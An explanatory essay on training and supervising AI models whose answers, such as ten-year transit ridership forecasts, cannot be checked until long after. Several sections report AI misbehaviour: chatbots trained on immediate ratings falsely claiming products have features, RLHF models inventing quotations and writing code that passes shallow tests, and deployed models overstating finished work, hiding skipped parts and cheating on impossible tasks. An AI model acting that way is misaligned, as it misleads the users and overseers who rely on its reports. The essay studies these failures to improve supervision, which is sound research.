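# Supervising AI answers that cannot be checked until long after they are given

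## Answers that must be used before they can be checked

Delayed verification occurs when people must act on an answer, or reward the system that gave it, well before anyone can find out whether it was right. Planners, doctors and investors have always faced this problem. It now affects AI because people ask models for ten-year forecasts, policy advice, research directions and judgements about whether a future system will be safe. Developers also train those models by scoring their answers, so someone has to assign a score years before the facts are known.

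Suppose a city council must vote this year on a new transit line. It asks an AI model whether the line will carry 40,000 riders a day ten years after opening, and the model replies with a probability, say 0.8. The outcome, here the number of riders who pass through the fare gates in the tenth year, will eventually settle the question. The question's resolution is the moment the city learns that number. The horizon is the time between the answer and its resolution, which here is ten years plus however long construction takes. Until then, the answer can only be rated by a judge, a person or model that doesn't know the outcome.

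### Where a training signal comes from

During training, a model produces answers, and a person or program scores each one or picks the better of two. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make answers like the preferred ones more likely, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. The score or comparison is the training signal. If a wrong answer scores well, training makes similar wrong answers more common.

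For some tasks, the training signal takes little effort to get. A program can run tests on code, proof-checking software can check a proof line by line, and a game of Go has a winner. Where no program can do the scoring, people often can, by labelling photographs or rating a chatbot's replies. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts problems by where their training signal could come from. The rows of its table are the two common ways of training, which are supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and reinforcement learning, in which it acts and receives a score.

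| | A program supplies the signal | People supply the signal | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) reported no general method of getting a training signal for tasks in the last column of its table. The city's question belongs in that column both because it is a long-term prediction and because someone needs the answer to design a transit system. The paper gives two reasons for the missing signal. A single person cannot take in everything that bears on economic policy or the security of a large computer network, and so cannot judge a system that makes decisions about it. A person might be able to judge those decisions in the very long run, for example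 by looking at several years of economic growth, but feedback that slow is hard to learn from.

Developers who lack a signal tend to use a proxy, a quantity they can measure or reward now in place of the outcome that matters. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction. It may track long-term benefit to society quite well until a developer trains a model hard on it. The model may then learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. In the transit case, the obvious proxy is the approval of the council members who read the model's report.

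The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, states the same observation as a rule: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This is a rule of thumb, supported mostly by the fact that AI has solved the benchmarks that were easy to check. Wei's list of what makes a task verifiable still helps explain why the ridership question is hard to check. The list has five items: a truth that everyone agrees on, a check that takes seconds, the ability to run many checks at once, little noise, and a scale for ranking solutions. A count of riders provides the agreed truth and the scale. But the check takes more than ten years, and few checks can run side by side. Hoque (2022), in *Accuracy and Uncertainty in Traffic and Transit Ridership Forecasts*, puts the number of large transit projects that opened in the United States between 1974 and 2019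 at about 283, or roughly six a year. The check is also very noisy, because chance can make a careless forecast come true or a sound one miss.

### Now, later or never

The council will ask the model many questions while planning the line, and the outcomes will become known at different times, if at all.

Users can check some of a model's answers at once. If the model writes a program to add up projected construction costs, an engineer can run it the same afternoon and compare the result with figures she already has. Preparation can make other tasks quick to check too. Wei points out that reading code for errors is tedious, but someone who has written thorough tests in advance can quickly check any number of solutions.

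The city can check the ridership forecast only later. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether the diet benefits a population.

Some answers can never be checked, because they concern an option that nobody tried. If the council votes no, there will be no riders to count and no way to check the forecast of 0.8. If it votes yes, it will learn how many people the line carried, but not how many a busway along the same street would have carried. These missing outcomes also distort the record of past forecasts. Among the possible reasons why transit lines fall short of their forecasts, Hoque lists one that Eliasson and Fosgerau had suggested: a project whose forecast happens to be too low does not get built, so it never enters the data. An unbiased forecaster would then look optimistic, because the lines that get built are disproportionately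 those whose forecasts were too high.

Finally, some questions have no outcome that would settle them. One example is whether a transit line is a better use of a city's money than a new hospital. In ten years the council will know the line's ridership and cost, but its members may still disagree because the answer depends partly on what the city ought to value. Long after a research programme's results are in, experts can also still disagree about whether it was a good bet.

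Questions about AI safety formally belong among those that resolve later, but waiting does not help with them. Time would show whether a powerful future system behaves well, but the harm if it behaved badly would be unacceptable. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to collect. Giving a drug to a patient provides direct feedback, but if the drug fails, the patient may already be dead. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not match what happens in a body. The direct test of a superintelligent system would be to deploy it, watch for a catastrophe and then correct the model, which nobody can do safely.

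### Late answers and difficult answers

Having to wait to check an answer is a different problem from finding it difficult to check. The ridership question only requires waiting, since a clerk can eventually read the number off the gates. A long proof, or a program with a well-hidden security flaw, can be checked immediately because everything a checker needs is on the page, but checking it takes expertise. The two problems often occur together because a judge who cannot wait for the outcome has to assess the reasoning instead, and the reasoning behind a ten-year forecast (land use, fares, fuel prices, competing roads) takes an expert to assess.

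*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), a talk on how to supervise AI on hard tasks, describes two usual ways to tell whether supervision is working. The first is to run the code or the experiment and see what happens. The second is to pay someone who knows more about the task for better labels. The second method fails as models improve, because the supply of people who know more runs out. The first is unsuitable when nobody wants to bring about the outcome being checked. Leike's example is checking whether an AI agent harmed a person somewhere in a long series of actions.

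Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task crisp if its success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though nobody can write down exact criteria for deciding. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy one on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A developer can reduce random errors by averaging ratings from more judges, but averaging does not remove a bias that the judges share, so the model learns it.

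By this vocabulary, the ridership question will become crisp in the tenth year. Grading the model's answer this year means judging an argument about the future of a city, and there is some reason to think that judges of such arguments tend to err in one direction. In *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the forecast was too high for about 70% of the 164 large American transit projects in a database. Professionals made those forecasts, and public bodies accepted them. The low forecasts missing from the database may account for some of the imbalance, though it is hard to say how much.

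Scientists have mostly corrected shared misjudgements by testing again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to drop it. Bowkis and colleagues cite this episode to argue that repeated testing corrects a field's errors, but less well where hypotheses are hard to test. When answers cannot be checked until their outcomes are known, errors can be corrected only as fast as those outcomes arrive.

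Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's research on supervising difficult tasks had not made much progress on hard fuzzy ones, despite concentrating on them for a good part of 2025. The team did not really know why, but its best guess was that extra reasoning does not help on the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks contain too few tasks that are hard to evaluate, and so may overstate what models can do on long pieces of work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports, from its author's own experience of using the models, that they oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

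### How much of the error anyone could have avoided

Suppose the city builds the line and it carries 31,000 riders in the tenth year. The answer of 0.8 now looks bad, but part of the error may have been unavoidable. The best available forecast is the probability an ideal reasoner would have given from the evidence that existed when the council asked. Even that forecast leaves some uncertainty that nobody could have removed at the time. The rest of the error is the gap between that forecast and the model's answer, which is the only part better supervision can reduce.

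Transit forecasts contain clear examples of both errors that forecasters could have corrected and errors they could not have foreseen. Ridership on the 164 projects averaged 24.6% below forecast, and Hoque and colleagues found an average shortfall of about 52% for forecasts made before 2000 and about 22% for later ones. Because the error ran in the same direction for decades, forecasters could have corrected it by looking at the record. The improvement after 2000, when federal funding rules introduced new methods of analysis, suggests that they did correct some of it. Between 2012 and 2018, however, bus ridership in American metropolitan areas fell by almost 15% and rail ridership by about 4%, while population and the economy grew. Hoque attributes most of the fall in bus ridership to ride-hailing services. A forecaster working in 2003 had no evidence about ride-hailing, and no training would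 have supplied it. The boundary between the two kinds of error is not entirely sharp, since an ideal reasoner in 2003 would still have allowed for some upheaval that nobody could name.

An ideal reasoner might apply the same record to the city's question. For the twelve projects in Hoque's data with between 30,000 and 50,000 riders a day, the median ridership was about 33% below forecast. If the city's consultants predict 60,000 riders, a shortfall of that size would leave about 40,000, and the answer to the council's question would be roughly as likely to be yes as no. Even this estimate is a guess, because it uses evidence from the early years to predict the tenth. Hoque's main sample measures ridership within two years of opening, and he had only 22 observations from more than five years after opening.

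### Scoring a probability

Forecasters commonly score a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. If the model gives a probability of 0.8 that the line will reach 40,000 riders, its score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the line does and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it falls short.

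Now suppose that the true chance, given everything anyone could know this year, is 0.6. A model that reports 0.8 will score 0.04 six times in ten and 0.64 four times in ten, for an average of 0.28. A model that reports 0.6 will score 0.16 six times in ten and 0.36 four times in ten, for an average of 0.24. No other report does better. For a stated probability p and a true chance q, the average score is

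q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The right-hand side splits the error into two parts. One part, q(1 − q), is the uncertainty that nobody could remove, and here it is 0.24 whatever the model reports. The other, (p − q)², is the squared distance between the model's report and the best available forecast. It is 0.04 for a report of 0.8 and zero for a report of 0.6, so honest reporting gives the lowest average error. Without the squaring, the score would be the plain gap between the probability and the outcome. A model facing a chance of 0.6 would then average 0.48 by reporting 0.6 and only 0.40 by reporting 1, so training on that score would teach it to claim certainty.

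The city cannot observe q. It builds one line and sees a 1 or a 0. If the line succeeds, the overconfident model scores 0.04 and the honest one 0.16, so on a single question the worse forecaster gets the better score six times in ten. The honest model's average advantage is 0.04 per question, but the difference between the two scores varies by about 0.2 from one question to the next. Around a hundred independent questions are needed before the advantage can be clearly distinguished from luck. At six openings a year, American transit building would take about sixteen years to supply that many, plus the ten-year wait for outcomes.

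A related measure is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model is well calibrated, about 60% of the lines to which it gives a 0.6 chance will meet their forecast. Calibration is useful but not sufficient. If 30% of lines meet their forecast, a model that gives every line a 0.3 chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot help a council choose between two of them. Its average Brier score is 0.21. A model that could sort the same lines into two equal groups, one with a 0.5 chance and the other with a 0.1 chance, would be just as well calibrated and would average 0.17.

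### Substitutes for the missing verdict

Researchers have proposed several ways to train a model to answer questions like the city's, whose outcomes take years to learn. The most direct is to wait, and to train the model on lines whose riders have since been counted. A developer can instead train on questions that resolve within weeks, such as next month's bus boardings, and hope that the skill carries over to ten-year forecasts. Another option is to use an early indicator, such as ridership in the second year instead of the tenth. In mutual scoring, which needs no outcome, several people or models answer the same question, and each earns a score based on how its answer relates to the others. Under process-based supervision, a judge rewards the steps of the work, such as looking up comparable lines, rather than the final number. In debate, two models argue for and against the forecast, and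 a weaker judge decides between them. Amplification splits the question into easier ones for many helpers to answer, and distillation then trains a single model to give the combined answer directly. In recursive delegation, AI systems do the checking and pass parts of it on to further AI systems. An early version is the recursive reward modelling of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which starts from the observation that real-world tasks do not come with a score attached.

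## What happens when people grade answers before the outcome is known

The most common substitute for a missing outcome is a person's opinion of the answer. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between answers. The procedure is the same for a ten-year forecast and a recipe request, because no step requires anyone to know the outcome.

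### From preferences to a training signal

Suppose a developer uses RLHF to train the model that the city council consults. The model has already learned to imitate examples of good reports, and now writes two about the proposed transit line. Report A gives a 0.8 chance of 40,000 riders, with a confident argument for it. Report B gives a 0.5 chance and includes a page on how often past forecasts were too high. A rater reads both and picks one, and the developer collects thousands of such choices.

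Paying people to rate every answer the model writes during training would cost too much. The developer therefore uses the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the standard formula. If the reward model returns r(A) for one report and r(B) for the other, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

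exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. If 60% of raters prefer report A to report B, the fitted gap between the two reports' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

In the last stage the answering model writes new reports, and the reward model's scores serve as the training signal. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from where it began. On average, training maximises

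reward − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A model that maximised this perfectly would multiply the odds of writing A rather than B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Say that the starting model writes a report like A one time in ten and a report like B otherwise. With β at 0.1, the raters' 60% preference multiplies those odds by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, and the trained model writes a report like A almost nine times in ten. Real training stops short of this optimum, and a model can write more than two kinds of report. Still, a mild lean among raters can become the model's normal behaviour.

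### Why training keeps the errors that raters miss

Raters notice many errors, and training on their choices removes them. If 40 of every 100 reports contain a serious mistake and raters catch 30 of those, training that replaces the 30 with sound reports leaves only 10 wrong. But the raters would now approve all 100, so a spot check by the same people would find no errors. The remaining errors may also become more common if they make reports more attractive, as when a forecast sounds more assured because it leaves out the record of past shortfalls.

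To judge how useful a forecast will be, the rater also has to predict its consequences, and the forecast itself is one of her main sources for that prediction. Her rating measures what *RLHS* calls foresight value, the benefit she expects given what she believes after reading the answer. A model can raise her rating by giving better advice or by making her more optimistic, and it gets the same reward either way.

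Graders have a well-documented bias towards agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on human preference data collected by Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on a model of those preferences sometimes made answers more agreeable but less truthful. The same paper notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. A council that already wants the line would probably give report A more than 60% of its votes.

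### Rating a purchase before and after it arrives

Liang and colleagues built an online shopping task to measure the damage. People rate a chatbot's answer before its consequences, which can then be looked up. The chatbot advises a customer choosing among three products, and only the chatbot has a table of their features. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and usually wants the cheapest product that meets it. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price she paid, so the best choice scores 1.

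The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and supplied the ratings. Each setting used 10,000 comparisons for training. When the customer rated the conversation straight away, training raised satisfaction but reduced the real benefit to the customer. In one run with Llama-2-7B, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average score for real benefit fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

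*RLHS* addresses this by delaying the rating until after a simulated outcome. The customer talks to the chatbot and makes a choice, a model simulates what happens next (the television arrives and either does or does not show 8K), and then she rates the service. With this one change, satisfaction in the same run ended at 0.41 and the customer's score at 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, with half using each kind. Participants rated the service twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

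| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differ. A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to choose the second chatbot and might slightly prefer the first.

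The ratings used in training came from a model, not from people. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the model chose between two shops the same way as the majority of 30 people every time, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. That is good agreement on a simple task, but ten scenarios is a small sample.

In a follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took the chatbots trained on immediate ratings and varied what each one was told about the cheapest product. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed otherwise 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When the table left the feature blank, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Forecasters are usually in this second position, as in the transit case, where nobody yet knows next decade's ridership. The study also used multiple-choice questions to estimate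 what the model took to be true. Those estimates deteriorated much less than its statements to customers, so the training seems to have made what the model said depend less on what it represented as true.

### What hindsight needs from the simulator

To remove the incentive to mislead, the simulation must be independent of the chatbot's answer, but it does not have to be accurate. A developer can make it independent by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. A false claim about 8K resolution then changes which product the customer buys, but not the features that product turns out to have. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small chatbot's own underlying model, which predicted consequences less well, the customer's score was still positive, at 0.12.

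The simulator's accuracy matters a great deal, however, for whether the model learns the right answer. In the shop, the simulator had only to report whether a listed product had a listed feature. For the transit line, it would have to predict ridership in the tenth year, which is what the council asked about. If the simulator assumed that lines usually meet their forecasts, hindsight ratings would reward report A, and if it assumed a typical shortfall, they would reward report B. The model would learn to reproduce the simulator's forecast, including any bias in it. That could still be better than learning to please raters, but it would add no knowledge about the future.

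To help decide how far ahead a rater should look, *RLHS* bounds the difference between a preference formed after seeing N steps of consequences and one formed after seeing all of them. The bound shrinks by a constant factor with each extra step. If benefits are discounted by 10% a year, each further year of hindsight cuts the bound by a tenth. The bound covers only the error from consequences the rater has not yet seen. A simulator can also get the seen consequences wrong, and for a ten-year forecast that error is likely to be larger.

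The paper also reports a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three machines had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it and the racks were adjustable, but the simulated outcome did not reveal that the cheaper machine had them too. Hindsight covers only the chosen option, so a council that built the line would still learn nothing about the busway. A version of the method that revealed the facts about all three products gave better results, but it requires someone who knows those facts.

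### Whether training teaches models to mislead people

The shopping chatbots learned from simulated raters, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported a similar effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators and tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. 35 experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. In each task, the evaluators saw the model's answers to the same 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

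After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three setups, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%, in the reading task that used a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. In programming, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators had not become careless, and the students judging the programs spent slightly longer on those written after training. The trained reading model invented more plausible quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

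Researchers widely cited this work as evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported serious faults. In the reading task, the training program cut each passage so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model did not receive the passage at all. So the answering model could not learn to be right, and the reward model could score only how convincing an argument sounded. When they reran the original setup, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

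Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming result may be more robust, although the training program also cut short roughly a third of those problems.

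The original team's reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer account of the same re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. The team argued that shortened inputs are common among developers who lack the resources to train on long texts. It said it had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to represent raters who have no time to check a long source. This is a weak defence of the original headline claim, because the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction. The paper's numbers are not a sound basis for estimating how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

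They are more useful as a picture of delayed verification, with the missing pages standing for future outcomes that nobody can supply when the answers are graded. In the rerun, training on general human preferences did make a model more accurate once everyone involved had the evidence. The comparison is limited because the answering model in the original experiment also lacked the evidence, so the experiment could not show whether a model that knows the truth will abandon it to satisfy a judge who does not. The shopping experiments showed that this does happen, at least in small models with simulated raters.

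### Overstated work in deployed models

It is harder to measure whether large commercial models behave this way, because it takes a careful user to notice. Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 Redwood Research post about models overselling their work is based mostly on his months of using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since succeeded. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that its parts could run without waiting for one another. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the model described the unused functions as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. Greenblatt had to ask directly whether it had done the conversion before the model said it had not.

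In another example of the same pattern, a model used a script to set up some new computers and reported that the job was done even though the script had printed errors. A model that was asked to reproduce a published experiment skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. Greenblatt rarely saw outright lies, and the models usually admitted a gap when he asked about it. He suspects this behavior comes from training on tasks where the grader could not easily see what was missing, so skipping a difficult part and saying little about it scored well. This explanation fits the shopping results, but it is a guess about private training methods, and he notes that some failures could come from a lack of ability.

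Having a second copy of the model review the work helped only partly. Reviewers often accepted the first model's account of what it had done, especially when nobody had told them what kind of cheating to look for. He estimated that measures designed for the specific problem solved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another.

Models look better in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its safety tests, described it as the company's best-aligned model so far by a significant margin. Greenblatt, who had not used the model, guessed from the card that it was somewhat better behaved than its predecessors, but he pointed out that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when told not to, much as earlier models had. The two accounts can both be right, because he gives models unusually long and difficult jobs that a company's standard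 tests may not include. He saw a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks about as hard to check as his own. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and a quick check doesn't help much.

### Helping a judge who already trusts the model

If raters miss errors, a developer might try to help them spot more. But a rater who knows that a model is usually right has good reason to believe it this time too. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple forms of help could overcome this trust. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants recorded a first guess, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the model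 was usually but not always right. Its own answer was correct on three of every four questions.

The participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time and their final answers 71% of the time, but copying the model would have given 75%. They moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, so the questioning helped somewhat. In 40 of the 72 conversations where a participant reached the right answer even though the model's was wrong, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the truth from its replies, or both. Judges who depend on contradictions will do worse against a model that argues consistently.

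Half the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation, a very simple form of debate. They relied less on the model and did better on the questions it got wrong. However, their overall accuracy of 73% was not reliably higher than the other group's 69%, and the probabilities they stated were slightly less accurate. A bonus for good questioning had no measurable effect. In a second study, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

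Earlier work had been more hopeful. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people talking to a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The best explanation may be that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the model. This approach helps only when people know things the model does not, and no council member knows what ridership will be in the tenth year.

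### When a judgement can stand in for an outcome

People can make reliable judgements without waiting for outcomes, and psychologists have a fairly good account of when. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuitions of firefighters, compared their conflicting findings in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when both the environment is regular enough that cues available now are connected to what happens later, and the expert has learned those connections through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

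A bus dispatcher deciding how many extra buses to run on a rainy Monday meets both conditions. Rain affects travel in much the same way each time, and by evening she knows whether the buses were full. After a few years she has made that decision hundreds of times.

Ridership ten years after a line opens is partly predictable, since past forecasts mostly erred in the same direction, but planners get little feedback on their own forecasts. If construction takes five years, a planner with a 35-year career can see tenth-year results only for lines she forecast in her first 20 years, and she will probably have worked on just a few. The council members who judge her forecast have even less practice. The raters in RLHF may have the least, as they often spend a few minutes on an answer and never learn how it turned out. People can still find patterns in the record of past projects that emerge too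 slowly for anyone to learn by experience, but a rater's sense that report A "feels right" is very weak evidence that its forecast is accurate.

For some fuzzy tasks there is no delay, because the reader's reaction is the outcome. If the city wants a letter explaining the new line to residents, a draft that readers find clearer and more pleasant than another is in fact clearer and more pleasant for those readers. Individual ratings of prose can be very noisy. *Machine Bullshit* asked people to identify empty rhetoric, vague wording and similar faults in chatbot answers, and agreement between raters was only slightly better than chance. But where at least 80% of the raters agreed, an AI judge given written definitions reached the same verdict every time, which suggests that the raters were responding to something in the text. A developer can average out that kind of noise by asking more people.

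A reader can enjoy an essay that argues for a conclusion and still be misled by it. Raters could reliably tell the council which of two ridership reports is easier to read. Training on that preference would produce clearer reports but would not make the 0.8 in them more accurate.

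## Training on outcomes once they arrive

Persuasive writing can win over a person rating a forecast, but it doesn't raise a model's reward if developers base that reward on the outcome, such as the number of riders counted at the fare gates. Developers have to wait for outcomes, but researchers have shortened the wait by asking questions that resolve within a day and by asking about past events while hiding the results from the model.

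### Asking one evening and scoring the next

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that trains models on new questions every day. The system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that are unimportant, unsafe or impossible to settle from public evidence, which leaves about 2,047 a day. The system keeps 500 of them, chosen to cover many subjects without near-duplicates.

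At eight in the evening, the model in training receives the questions. It makes four attempts at each one, and must search the web at least once before stating a probability. The system stores every attempt in full, including the searches and the reasoning. At half past eight the next evening, it looks up the outcomes and gives each attempt a reward equal to its negative Brier score. It then replays the stored attempts and adjusts the model to make those with higher rewards more likely.

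Han and colleagues trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in this way for eight days, saving a copy of each every day. They gave all the copies the same 500 questions on a single day, so that an easy batch could not favour the later copies. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. The trained models also did better than the untrained ones on a daily test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, and in some cases beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

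No outcome could leak into this training, because none existed when the models answered. However, the models could look up prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices imply probabilities, so some of the gain may have come from learning to consult those prices. The system also discarded questions when it could not find an outcome at the scheduled time. This happened to 35.65% of questions over five days, usually because a source published late or an event was postponed or cancelled. Discarding them could leave a gap in what the models learn. For example, a question about whether the city council will approve the transit line tomorrow might drop out of training because the council postpones the vote.

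### Replaying the past

Developers can avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved. The model forecasts from documents dated no later than the question, and a program immediately scores the forecast against the known outcome. Testing a forecaster this way is called backtesting. The events must have happened after the model's training text ends, or the model may reproduce the outcomes from that text instead of forecasting them.

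In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), an automated pipeline wrote questions using only news published before a given date. A second language model, which could read later news, determined what had happened. The team trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions dated from July 2024 to January 2025, with horizons of days to several weeks. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, it favours honest reports.

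The test questions dated from February 2025 onwards. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, training reduced the average Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. On 500 questions from the automated pipeline, it reduced the score from 0.243 to 0.198. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the untrained model. An untrained model seven times larger scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions and 0.226 on the pipeline questions. Training also reduced calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10 on the Metaculus questions and from 0.17 to 0.06 on the pipeline questions.

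Yes-or-no questions are a noisy way to train reasoning, because a model can get half of them right by luck. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore used questions without a list of options, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. A language model wrote about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,321 news articles. Another model rejected most of these as invalid or redundant, and further filters left 52,183. An 8-billion-parameter model trained mainly on this set became competitive with much larger models on 302 later questions. Training also raised the accuracy of an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points.

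For open-ended questions, the model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. Under an adapted Brier score, it earns 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the best report is q = p, which earns p² on average. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, reported at q = 0.05, earns an average of 0.0025, hardly more than the 0 for a useless answer given with zero confidence. Models trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding one point for every right answer. The best report is still q = p, but the same guess now earns p + p², or 0.0525, on average. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose.

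### Finding evidence and using it

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find its own articles, whereas Turtel and Chandak's models learned from articles that someone else had selected. Their AlphaBet system lets the model search a news archive limited to articles published by the forecast date. The training set contained 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each event on several dates, which gave 3,965 tasks with a median horizon of eight days. The same outcome can therefore be used to score forecasts made three weeks and three days ahead.

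AlphaBet reduced the Brier score of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events. On FutureX, another forecasting benchmark, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. These scores range from 0 to 2 because they add up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer. Assigning every answer equal probability would score 0.771 on the first set and 0.680 on the second. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668 on the first set. Using several dates helped most with forecasts more than two weeks ahead.

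A model can forecast badly because it failed to find the right evidence or because it misjudged the evidence it found. Ye and colleagues separate the two errors mathematically. Let q be the best available forecast from everything in the archive, h the best forecast from the articles the model actually found, and p the probability it reports. For a yes-or-no question, averaged over many cases,

(q − p)² = (q − h)² + (h − p)².

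The first term on the right is the information gap and the second is the reporting gap. The sum has no cross term because h is the average of q over all cases where the model would have found the same articles.

Suppose the model reads only the consultants' report on the transit line. Reports like this one appear equally often when the full record supports a forecast of 0.6 and when it supports 0.4, so the best forecast from the report alone is 0.5. If the model forecasts 0.8, its average squared distance from the forecast the full record supports is (0.2² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.10. The information gap, between 0.5 and the full-record forecast, accounts for 0.01 of this, and the reporting gap, between 0.8 and 0.5, accounts for 0.09. Even a search that found the full record would remove little of the error unless the model also learned to be less confident.

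To measure the two effects, Ye and colleagues collected the articles that the model had found before and after training. They then gave each set to both versions of the model, with searching switched off. The resulting Brier scores were:

| | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model reads | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained model reads | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

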